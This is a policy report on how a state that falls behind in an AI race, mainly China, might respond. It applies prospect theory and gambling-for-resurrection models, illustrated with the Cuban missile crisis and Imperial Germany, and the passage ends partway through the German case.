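# Gambling for resurrection, prospect theory and states that fall behind in AI

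## What falling behind in AI means and how a state might respond

When one state pulls further ahead of another in artificial intelligence (AI), the state behind can take bigger risks in the hope of catching up, or it can settle for second place. Theories of international relations differ on which is more likely. Most of their evidence comes from wars, crises and declining great powers, so applying them to AI takes some care.

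In this report, the laggard is the state that is behind in AI capability, and the leader is its rival. The AI gap is the distance between them, measured in months of model capability, in computing power, or in military and economic use. A state is reckless when it accepts a higher chance of disaster for a chance to avoid defeat.

How a state responds to falling behind matters to any government considering a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Anthropic, an American AI developer, has argued for widening the lead by other means. In *2028* (2026), it argues that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24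 months. It also argues that a close race would push firms in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic stands to gain from limits on its Chinese competitors. Apart from that interest, its argument lacks an account of how the laggard would react. A wider lead gives the leader time for caution in its own laboratories, but if it makes the laggard more reckless, the leader also faces more danger from abroad.

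### AGI and decisive strategic advantage

Definitions of AGI vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, notes that most definitions share three elements: the system performs valuable tasks at or above human level, works across a general range of tasks, and has some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how it could follow AGI quickly. AI systems that help design better AI systems could set off a self-reinforcing cycle, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months at the start of such a cycle might then grow into a very large one.

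A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could provide one by cancelling an adversary's nuclear deterrent, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this unlikely because a state could never test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender has inexpensive countermeasures such as decoys, randomised movements and systems with no network connection. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed laggard could lose the AI contest and still be safe from invasion. However, Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that political leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A laggard that wrongly expects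 its rival to gain a decisive advantage may behave just as dangerously as one whose expectation is correct.

### How far behind China is

In most discussions of the subject, China is the state that has fallen behind. Analysts usually measure the gap in months, counting back to when the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. The most direct measure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines test results into a single index of model capability. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the top of that index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

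Newer figures mostly compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This comparison is a rough proxy for the US–China gap because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind, or 8 points on its index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models closed, in which case these figures overstate China's lag.

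Results differ somewhat on tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and a set of longer simulated attacks on computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched American models released four months earlier, and on the long attacks it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI cautioned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, and did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jump that two American models made in April 2026.

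Evidence from the autumn suggests they have not done so quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026 was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, and open models trailed by about 7 months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government evaluation with a similar result for Kimi K3, then the strongest open model on these tasks. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published in late November, gives a possible lag of up to nine months and cites export controls and a crackdown on copying among the causes.

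Other sources describe almost no gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, put the lead at around 3 percent in October. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost.

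Estimates of the lag differ partly because analysts use different units and tests. A lag of 8 points on Epoch AI's index is about 5 percent of the leading model's score, but it amounts to four months of progress. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to, and finds that the public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that releases come in jumps, so the lag also depends on which neighbouring American model the analyst picks for comparison. A range of four to nine months fits most of the 2026 evidence. The gap on cyber tasks narrowed up to the summer and may have widened since, though the tests differ too much to be certain.

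### Computing power and actual use

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. That difference alone would imply that Chinese models lag by about 13 months, but they are only about six and a half months behind. The article attributes much of the discrepancy to distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap.

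Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with few chips to keep up. The laboratory can find better algorithms and data faster than its richer rivals, replicate their innovations, or make use of their models, for example by training on text that those models generate. The last two depend on the leader's work, so the lag in months could grow quickly if the leader cut off access, even if the laggard's own research went as well as before. Computing power also limits how many copies of a model a country can run, so a laggard with an equally good model but a sixteenth of the chips could run far fewer copies.

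Military use is harder to measure. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes a lead of a few months as almost meaningless on the battlefield, because armed forces need years to absorb a new technology. Anthropic, by contrast, expects governments to field new capabilities within weeks. Both could be right, because some models take longer to deploy than others. A state can almost immediately use a model that finds software vulnerabilities, but a model that guides weapons needs secure data, suitable hardware and trained people.

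A country can trail in AI models and still do well at using AI in manufacturing. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the same commission that proposed the AGI programme, describes how China's factories produce data that improve its industrial AI, and notes that American chip controls do little to stop this. Leaders of a country in this position may not think they are losing, but we would need separate evidence to know whether this is true of China's leaders.

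### What a laggard can do

Several of the available responses are dangerous. The mildest is to cut corners by building or deploying AI with less testing and fewer safeguards to gain speed or performance. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that commercial rivalry already leads companies to do this, and that the consequences grow as the systems become more capable.

A state that is behind can also steal, either through distillation or by taking a finished model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* discusses a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028, steals both algorithms and weights, and never fully catches up.

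Sabotage aims to slow the leader down, for instance through a cyberattack on a data centre. Mueller notes that such attacks could remain covert, which weakens the threat of retaliation because a government cannot easily punish an attacker it cannot identify. A preventive attack goes further, using force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A lagging state can also escalate in another area, by making threats over territory or relying more on nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

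The laggard has cautious options too:

- It can retrench, which means cutting its commitments, spending or aims to fit its reduced power.
- It can bargain for limits that bind both sides. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards for telling military AI from civilian AI.
- It can align with the leader, accepting the leader's rules in return for access to its chips and models.
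- It can switch to another contest, such as industrial robots or cheap models for export, where it has better prospects.

A government can combine these responses. It might stop trying to build the most capable models and invest in factories instead, while still stealing from the leader.

### Effort and risk

Effort and risk are separate choices for a state in an AI race, although discussions often treat "racing harder" and "taking more risk" as the same thing. Effort is the money, chips and people the state commits, and risk is how wide a spread of outcomes it accepts. A state that doubles its budget for well-tested data centres raises its effort without becoming reckless, while one that closes laboratories and turns to sabotage lowers its effort but raises its risk. Research on contests has found that competitors who are far behind tend to reduce their effort, but this alone does not show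 that they become safer.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose we score a laggard's outcome from 0 to 100, where 0 is disaster and 60 is parity with the leader. The laggard has two options, and the result of each depends on a coin toss.

| Option | Cost | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested programme at home | $10 billion | 50 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
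| Theft and hasty deployment | $4 billion | 70 | 0 | 35 | 1,225 |

The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The variance is the average squared distance from the expected value, and it measures how spread out the outcomes are. The tested programme has a higher expected value and a lower variance than theft. Theft costs less than half as much and takes less effort, but it has an even chance of ending in disaster.

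A risk-neutral government considers only the average score, so it chooses the tested programme. A risk-averse government will accept a lower average for a narrower spread, so it might prefer a guaranteed 38 to the programme's average of 40. A risk-seeking government will accept a lower average for a wider spread, so it may choose theft. But a government can also choose theft without being risk-seeking. If its leaders regard every score below 60 as the same defeat, the tested programme cannot succeed, while theft succeeds half the time. Reckless behaviour can therefore result from leaders' psychology or from what they stand to gain or lose.

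Five arguments address which way a laggard will go:

- According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, leaders who see themselves as losing accept gambles that they would otherwise refuse.
- The theory of gambling for resurrection holds that leaders may try a long shot that is bad for their state when a moderate failure would cost them as much personally as a disaster.
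- Theories of preventive action predict that a state will act while it still can if it expects its weakness to become permanent.
- Some models of technology races imply that only a laggard close enough to win has reason to take risks, so that a wider gap would make it more careful.
- Research on retrenchment suggests that states falling behind usually cut their losses.

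## The argument from prospect theory that losses make states take risks

Prospect theory, the first of the five arguments, dates from a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their evidence came from choices about money, and political scientists later used the theory to explain why leaders start wars and escalate crises. If the theory also holds in an AI race, falling behind could make a government reckless even when the reckless option is worse for it on average.

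### How the theory works

Before 1979, most economists described choice under risk with expected utility theory. In this theory, a person assigns a utility to each final outcome, weights each utility by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Only final outcomes matter, so someone who has $5,000 should choose the same way whether they had $4,000 or $6,000 the day before.

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they already have but can also be what they expected or hoped to have. Someone who had $6,000 yesterday probably sees having $5,000 today as a loss. When all of a person's likely outcomes lie below the reference point, that person is in the domain of losses.

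A value function describes how good or bad each gain or loss feels. It flattens with distance from the reference point, so the difference between losing $100 and losing $200 feels larger than the difference between losing $1,100 and losing $1,200. People therefore gamble when they are losing, because once they expect to lose something, the chance of losing more does not deter them much. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, which Kahneman and Tversky called loss aversion.

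People also give too much weight to unlikely outcomes and too little to likely ones, and they care more about a rise in probability from 99 to 100 percent than about one from 10 to 11 percent.

Kahneman and Tversky put two versions of a choice to samples of 95 people. In the first version, people could take 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a month's income for a typical household, or an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Eighty percent took the certain 3,000. The second version replaced the gains with losses, and 92 percent preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. The gamble averaged a gain of 3,200 in the first version and a loss of 3,200 in the second, so most people chose the option that was 200 pounds worse on average both times. Psychologists call this switch from avoiding risk with gains to taking it with losses the reflection effect, and it is the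 part of the theory that matters most for a state that is falling behind.

### The formulas and two worked choices

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on these ideas. They recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions each, and had them choose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of certain amounts. From the answers they estimated a value function for gains and losses of size x:

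- for a gain, value = x^0.88
- for a loss, value = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 produces the flattening, and the factor of 2.25 is loss aversion. For a loss with probability p, they estimated this decision weight:

- weight = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

We score a gamble with one possible loss by multiplying the value of the loss by its decision weight. Prospect theory predicts that a person will choose the option with the least negative score. The table shows the scores for three options, each with an expected loss of 100.

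| Option | Value of the loss | Decision weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 100 for certain | −129 | 1 | −129 |
| 50% chance of losing 200 | −238 | 0.45 | −108 |
| 5% chance of losing 2,000 | −1,807 | 0.11 | −201 |

A person who follows these formulas would choose the even chance of losing 200 over the certain loss of 100. Losing 200 hurts them less than twice as much as losing 100, and they treat the 50 percent chance as if it were only 45 percent. But the same person would rather lose 100 for certain than run a 5 percent chance of losing 2,000, because they treat the 5 percent chance as if it were 11 percent.

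Loss aversion does not affect either result. The factor of 2.25 multiplies every score in the table, so removing it would leave the ranking unchanged. When an option might bring either a gain or a loss, loss aversion makes people more careful. Participants would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they could win about $200. The gambling comes from the flattening and the distorted probabilities, so commentators who say that loss aversion makes losing states reckless have the mechanism wrong.

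The participants' answers show the same pattern. The median participant considered a 95 percent chance of losing $100 no worse than losing $84 for certain, and so would have taken that gamble to avoid a certain loss of $90. But a 5 percent chance of losing $100 seemed as bad as losing $8 for certain, more than its average loss of $5. Of the 25 participants, 22 mostly took risks when losses were likely and avoided them when losses were unlikely, and did the opposite with gains. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people have no general taste or distaste for risk. If so, a leader's caution in good times is poor evidence of how that leader will act when losing.

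The theory predicts that a lagging state will gamble to avoid a likely defeat but be cautious about a small chance of ruin. A government that expects to lose the AI race, and can launch a sabotage campaign with equal odds of succeeding and backfiring, faces something like the choice between the first two rows. A government deciding whether to skip safety tests, when skipping them carries a small chance of catastrophe at home, is closer to the third row. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about sabotage than about corner-cutting, at least when leaders recognise the chance of catastrophe.

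Prospect theory may not apply to small chances of catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people sometimes overweight very small probabilities and sometimes ignore them, and that their pattern for unlikely outcomes holds only if the outcomes are not extreme. Their formulas fit probabilities between 5 and 95 percent reasonably well, and the largest loss they tested was $400. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of an AI system is far outside that range.

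### From laboratory choices to foreign policy

Vieider and Vis (2019) describe in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making* how the theory changed economists' thinking about uncertainty before political scientists took it up. Jack Levy worked out many of its implications for international relations in a series of articles in the 1990s. He argued that states try harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, and that they take larger risks to avoid or recover a loss. He drew on evidence that people get used to gains quickly but are slow to accept losses. If one state seizes territory from another, both governments may soon regard it as theirs, and both will take risks to keep or recover it.

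Rose McDermott tested the theory on American presidents in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). By April 1980 Jimmy Carter had spent five months failing to free the American hostages in Tehran, and his popularity was falling. He approved a rescue that depended on helicopters crossing the Iranian desert at night, and eight servicemen died in the attempt. McDermott contrasts this with the Suez crisis of 1956, when Dwight Eisenhower was popular and secure and cautiously refused to back the British and French attack on Egypt.

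In *Balancing Risks* (2004), Jeffrey Taliaferro argues that when leaders of great powers fear losing relative power or prestige, they start and prolong costly wars in distant regions that matter little to their states' security. His cases include Japan's path to war in 1941. Taliaferro's version is the closest to the AI case because a laggard loses relative power as the gap widens, even if its own technology improves every year.

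### Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba

The Soviet decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba is a useful test because the Soviet Union was behind in an important technology and its leader knew it. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. American satellites showed that the United States was ahead, and a senior Pentagon official said so publicly in October 1961. A year later the United States had well over 100 missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, while the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen that could reach the United States.

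Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had other reasons to feel that he was losing. His attempts to force the Western powers out of Berlin had failed. The United States had backed an invasion of his new ally, Cuba, in April 1961, and he expected another. In May 1962 he persuaded his colleagues to secretly send nuclear missiles to Cuba.

In *Prospect Theory and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2001), Mark Haas argues that Khrushchev was in the domain of losses when he decided to deploy missiles secretly in Cuba. If he did nothing, he could expect several more years of clear inferiority while Soviet factories built long-range missiles, and he might lose Cuba in the meantime. If the deployment worked, it would protect Cuba and repair much of the missile imbalance at once. If the Americans discovered it too early, he risked humiliation or war. Prospect theory predicts that a leader in this position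 will gamble on worse odds than a plain weighing of harms and benefits would justify, and Haas argues that Khrushchev did.

The end of the crisis also fits the theory. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Khrushchev had been willing to risk a political defeat, but as the danger of nuclear war grew he backed down. On 28 October he agreed to remove the missiles in return for Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba and his private promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

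However, we can explain the deployment without psychology. The Soviet Union was short of long-range missiles but had plenty of medium-range ones that could hit American cities from Cuba. Moving them was far quicker and cheaper than building a new long-range force. The United States had placed similar missiles in Turkey and the Soviet Union had put up with it, so Khrushchev could reasonably hope that Kennedy would accept a finished deployment. A risk-neutral leader who thought the secret would probably hold might have done the same.

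Which explanation is right depends on the odds Khrushchev had in mind, and he left no estimate. Anastas Mikoyan, one of his closest colleagues, warned him that the Americans would find the missiles and would not tolerate them. If Khrushchev privately agreed, his decision looks like the kind of gamble that prospect theory predicts. If he thought Mikoyan was wrong, he misjudged the odds, which is compatible with any theory. The case is consistent with prospect theory but does not strongly favour it.

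Case selection is another weakness. Researchers are drawn to dramatic gambles, but a fair test would also count the times when a losing state did not gamble. The Soviet Union trailed the United States in nuclear forces from 1945 until well after 1962, and in most of those years its leaders tried nothing comparable to placing missiles in Cuba.

### Evidence from experiments

The laboratory evidence is much stronger than the historical evidence. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, adjusting the sums to local incomes. Pooling all countries, they reproduced 94 percent of the results for single questions. They also reproduced 12 of the 13 contrasts between pairs of questions on which Kahneman and Tversky had built the theory. However,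 77 percent of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

The reflection effect was the least reliable part, replicating in 73 percent of the combinations of question pair and country, while the other effects replicated everywhere. It held everywhere for likely gains and losses, and failed in some countries for unlikely ones:

- The reversal between a certain 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000 appeared in all 19 countries.
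- The reversal between a 0.2 percent chance of 3,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of 6,000 appeared in 84 percent of countries.
- The reversal between a certain 5 and a 0.1 percent chance of 5,000 appeared in 63 percent of countries.
- The reversal between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000 appeared in only 16 percent of countries.

The evidence gives good support to the prediction that a laggard will gamble to avoid a likely defeat, but less to the prediction that it will be cautious about a small chance of ruin. The 19 countries included mainland China, where the effects among 259 participants had weakened less than in most other places. Ruggeri and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their Chinese participants were mostly young graduates answering questions about imaginary money, so the result shows only that the theory is not limited to Western countries.

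Politicians might behave differently from the public, since their work involves taking risks and they have advisers. Several experiments have tested this, some by asking participants to choose between two programmes for saving lives. In Sheffer and Loewen's (2019) version for members of parliament, 400 people will die under programme A, while programme B offers a 33 percent chance that nobody will die and a 66 percent chance that 600 will. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of lives saved. If politicians prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved but the risky one when they read about deaths, they are reacting to the wording, because the expected number of deaths is nearly the same under both programmes.

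The results agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament imaginary political decisions and standard gambles for real money. The politicians departed from expected utility theory as prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people do. An earlier experiment, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, likewise found that politicians were less willing than students to gamble over losses.

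Other studies found no such restraint. *In a league of their own* compared 211 local politicians in the Netherlands with 260 students and found little difference between their judgements. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that they made the usual errors at least as often as the public did. Framing strongly affected their choices about risk, and they were more inclined than the public to keep investing in a failing project. This tendency is worrying in an AI race, because a government that has already spent heavily on catching up might keep spending more.

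These experiments make it hard to argue that office or experience protects politicians from the effect. But none tested a head of government in a real crisis. Most of the participants were legislators in democracies, and their possible losses were small or imaginary. Tversky and Kahneman thought that payment made little difference to such choices, but no laboratory can reproduce the stakes of a war.

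### Three objections

Critics of prospect theory in international relations accept most of the laboratory findings. They doubt that the findings carry over to states.

**Analysts can choose the reference point to fit the outcome.** They can say that a state's leaders felt they were losing if it gambles, or winning if it avoids risk. Levy raised this problem in a 1997 review. Prospect theory does not solve it, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had no formal theory of how people frame a choice. The problem matters little in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the reference point by wording the question, but nobody sets it for a government.

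A researcher can reduce the problem by identifying the reference point from speeches, plans and internal records that date from before the decision, or by running experiments. Linde and Vis, for example, wrote scenarios in which a politician was doing well on votes but badly on policy, or the reverse, and found that votes mattered more. So even if a state is losing ground, its leaders may not feel that they are losing if their own position is secure. Jonathan Mercer, in a 2005 review, pointed out that rival theories have a similar weakness, since explaining a decision by a leader's preferences also requires finding out what those preferences were. That is fair, but prospect theory depends so heavily on a reference point that can't be observed directly that it needs better evidence than most case studies provide.

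**States are not individuals.** Kahneman and Tversky studied people choosing alone. Governments decide through committees, ministries and armed forces, whose members may have different reference points, and argument among them could weaken or strengthen the effect. The theory should work best where one person dominates, as Khrushchev did in 1962. It should work less well for slow decisions with many participants, such as how thoroughly a country's laboratories test their models. A decision to attack a data centre is more likely to rest with a single leader.

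**Real choices seldom include a certain loss.** Laboratory questions often ask people to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome, and people give extra weight to certainty. Levy noted that in foreign policy, doing nothing is usually a gamble too. A state that is behind in AI and stays cautious might still catch up if the leader has setbacks.

The original experiments partly answer this. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a 90 percent chance of losing 3,000 and a 45 percent chance of losing 6,000. Neither loss is certain and both options cost 2,700 on average, yet 92 percent of 66 people chose the larger, less likely loss. Ruggeri and colleagues found the corresponding reversal between gains and losses in every country they studied. When Kahneman and Tversky cut the chances to 0.2 percent for the smaller loss and 0.1 percent for the larger, 70 percent of people chose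 the smaller one. The theory can therefore predict risk-taking when no loss is certain, but only if leaders consider a loss likely.

Barry O'Neill made a more technical criticism in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (2001). Economists can say that someone is risk-seeking about money because dollars come in equal units, but security and prestige have no such units. If we cannot say whether losing an ally is twice as bad as losing a border province, we cannot compare the average outcome of a gamble between them with the safe option, so we cannot tell whether a leader who takes the gamble is seeking risk. The same problem applies to any 0-to-100 score for the outcome of an AI race. We can use such scores to show how the theory works, but not to measure how risk-seeking a real government is.

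### Reference points for a state that is behind in AI

Little published work seems to apply prospect theory to rivalry in AI, so predictions about a state that has fallen behind are extrapolations from choices about money and from older crises. These predictions depend mostly on which reference point the state's leaders use, which could be its own past, parity with the leading state, or a goal that its government has announced.

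In this invented example, a laggard stands at 20 on a scale where 60 is parity. A steady programme will certainly take it to 40. A gamble gives it an even chance of reaching 60 or staying at 20, so both options average 40. The 1992 formulas, which use slightly different weights for gains than for losses, give the following scores.

| Reference point | Steady programme | Gamble | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
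| Own past (20) | 14.0 | 10.8 | Steady programme |
| Parity (60) | −31.4 | −26.2 | Gamble |
| Declared goal (80) | −57.8 | −54.6 | Gamble, by a smaller margin |

Leaders who compare their country with its own past will usually see gains, because AI models improve quickly even in a country that is behind. Under prospect theory, these leaders should be cautious however wide the gap becomes. A ban on chip exports to the country could change this if it made its capabilities fall or took away growth that its leaders had been counting on.

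Leaders who expect parity see any gap as a loss, and the theory predicts that they will gamble. But a wider gap does not necessarily make them gamble more. If the leading state pulls further ahead, so that parity moves from 60 to 80 while the laggard's options stay the same, the gamble's advantage falls from about 5 points to about 3 (bottom row). Gambling is most attractive in this example when a win would exactly erase the loss. Once even a win would leave the laggard behind, the value function flattens, so the good and bad results feel more alike. The theory therefore predicts a large change in behaviour when leaders begin to see themselves as losing, but no steady increase in recklessness as the lag grows.

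When a government has declared a goal, the time left to meet it matters more than how far behind the government is. A government that has promised to lead the world by a certain year may see itself as losing even while it catches up. The pressure to gamble should rise as the deadline approaches and failure becomes likely, and it should ease if the government quietly drops or redefines the goal.

A state that sees itself facing a loss can still reject a gamble. This report's opening example compared a well-tested programme, which ends at 50 or 30, with theft and hasty deployment, which ends at 70 or 0. With parity at 60 as the reference point, the formulas give about −30 for the tested programme and about −34 for theft. The laggard chooses the safer option even though it is in the domain of losses, because theft has a lower average and a far worse bad outcome.

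Reference points also shift over time. If leaders are as slow to accept losses as Levy suggests, a state that falls behind might keep measuring itself against parity for years, and become cautious only when it gets used to second place. The leading state may quickly come to see its lead as normal. It would then count any narrowing of the gap as a loss, and prospect theory would predict that it takes risks too. Establishing which reference point Beijing uses requires evidence from China as well as the theory.

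## The argument that threatened leaders gamble to stay in office

Prospect theory explains reckless choices by the way people perceive losses, while the theory of gambling for resurrection explains them without assuming such a bias. A leader and the state have different things to lose. A leader who expects to lose office anyway may choose a long shot that is bad for the country, because a heavier defeat would leave the leader no worse off.

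### Insolvent banks

The idea comes from banking. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million, but its loans are worth only $95 million. If it closes today, the depositors lose $5 million and the owners get nothing. The owners could instead put the $95 million into a property scheme that has a 20 percent chance of returning $130 million and an 80 percent chance of returning $50 million. The scheme returns only $66 million on average, so it is a bad investment. But if it succeeds, the owners keep $30 million, and if it fails, they still get nothing and the depositors lose $50 million.

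The owners of a healthy bank would refuse the same scheme because they would be risking their own money, so the temptation appears only when the bank is insolvent or close to it. Economists have used this reasoning to explain part of the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators let hundreds of insolvent lenders stay open and many of them moved into riskier investments. The government had insured the deposits, so savers had little reason to withdraw their money, and taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

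### Why judging by results tempts a losing leader

Downs and Rocke (1994) applied the idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. A head of government usually knows far more about a foreign conflict than citizens do, so citizens cannot tell whether going to war was a sensible decision at the time. They judge by the result and remove a leader whose war goes badly.

Under this rule, a leader who made the best possible decision in a hard case can still lose office through bad luck, and the citizens then lose a capable leader. But the rule also discourages leaders from starting needless wars. Once a war is going badly, however, making peace would confirm the failure and end the leader's career, so the leader fights on, even though the citizens would stop the war if they knew what the leader knows.

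Suppose citizens remove their leader whenever the result for the state is below zero. The leader of a losing state has two options:

| Option | Result for the state | Expected result | Leader's chance of staying in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make peace | −2 for certain | −2 | 0% |
| Fight on | 20% chance of +1, 80% chance of −10 | −7.8 | 20% |

Fighting on is almost four times as bad for the state on average, but it is the only option that gives the leader any chance of survival. Even a leader who knows the odds exactly and has no taste for risk would choose it.

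Citizens could remove the temptation to gamble by forgiving small defeats. If they kept a leader after a −2 and removed one only after a −10, making peace would be the safe choice for every leader. However, a leader who wanted a needless war could then start one and stay in office by quitting early. For this reason, Downs and Rocke treat gambling for resurrection as a side effect of the rule that deters adventurism.

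### A version in which everyone knows the facts

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows in a model that a leader can have reason to gamble even when everyone knows how the conflict is going. This is because the people whose support the leader needs cannot credibly promise to forgive a bad result. They would be better off if they could, but once the bad result has happened, they have no reason to keep the leader.

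In the model, each of n supporters backs the leader with probability s, which rises as the outcome of the conflict improves. The leader stays in office if more than half of them do so. The chance of survival is roughly:

- chance of survival = Φ[√n × (s − 0.5)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance above or below the halfway mark into a probability. With 200 supporters, a leader whose support probability is 0.4 has about an 8 percent chance of survival, and one at 0.6 has about a 92 percent chance.

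A leader who expects 0.4 for certain could switch to a strategy with equal chances of 0.2 and 0.6. The average is still 0.4, but the chance of survival rises from 8 to 46 percent. For a leader who already expects 0.6, a similar gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 would cut the chance of survival from 92 to 54 percent. The same leader would therefore gamble only when the outlook is bad.

Prospect theory predicts much the same pattern, so it is hard to tell the two theories apart by watching what leaders do. Their predictions differ when a leader's fortunes don't match the state's. If a state is losing but its leader is safe in office, prospect theory still predicts gambling as long as the leader feels the loss, whereas Goemans and Fey's model predicts caution.

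In the model, the state with the better prospects can remove the opposing leader's reason to gamble by offering a settlement good enough for that leader to survive at home. Whether it does so depends on how much the outcome matters to each leader's supporters. If it matters more to supporters in the losing state, their leader needs a generous settlement, and the winning state prefers to let the gamble happen.

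### Which leaders have least to lose

A leader's incentive to gamble depends on whether a moderate defeat brings the same punishment as a disaster. This is the central argument of Hein Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000), which compares three kinds of regime. After a moderate defeat, democratic leaders may lose office, but seldom their freedom or their lives. Dictators can often survive one by suppressing the opposition. Mixed regimes shut much of the population out of power but are not repressive enough to silence it, so even a moderate defeat can bring revolution.

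Suppose a leader values staying in power at 100, a quiet retirement at 40, and prison, exile or death at 0, and the gamble again succeeds 20 percent of the time. These numbers are invented.

| Regime | After a moderate defeat | After a disaster | Value of accepting defeat | Value of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Retirement | Prison, exile or death | 40 | 20 |
| Repressive dictatorship | Stays in power | Prison, exile or death | 100 | 20 |
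| Mixed regime | Prison, exile or death | Prison, exile or death | 0 | 20 |

Goemans expects democracies and dictatorships to abandon losing wars, and only the leaders of mixed regimes to gamble by fighting on in the hope that their luck will turn.

The result for democracies, though, depends on a disaster being worse for the leader personally than a moderate defeat. If a defeated president would retire in comfort either way, gambling is worth 52 and accepting defeat is worth 40, so an elected leader would gamble too. Downs and Rocke's argument describes this situation, since removal from office is the only punishment.

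### Germany's submarine decision

Imperial Germany is Goemans's main example of a mixed regime. Its parliament had limited power, and landowners, industrialists, generals and senior officials dominated the government. At the last election before the First World War, the Socialists became the largest party in parliament with 110 seats, which alarmed this elite. Workers made enormous sacrifices during the war and expected something in return, but the elite did not want to give them political reform.

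Goemans and Fey argue that Germany's rulers planned to reward workers with the gains of victory. The rulers intended to settle Germans on land taken from Poland and the Baltic coast, and considered giving deserving soldiers land in Belgium and France. Payments from the defeated countries would spare Germans higher taxes. The historian L. L. Farrar, whom Goemans and Fey cite, found that German leaders saw achieving their war aims as an alternative to reform, and thought a disappointing peace would mean reform or even revolution. British politicians could reward workers by extending the vote, and in 1918 they passed a law that more than doubled the electorate.

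As early as November 1914, German leaders had concluded that they could not win if their enemies stayed united. By the end of 1916 they were even more pessimistic. The army's offensive at Verdun had failed, and Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war continued.

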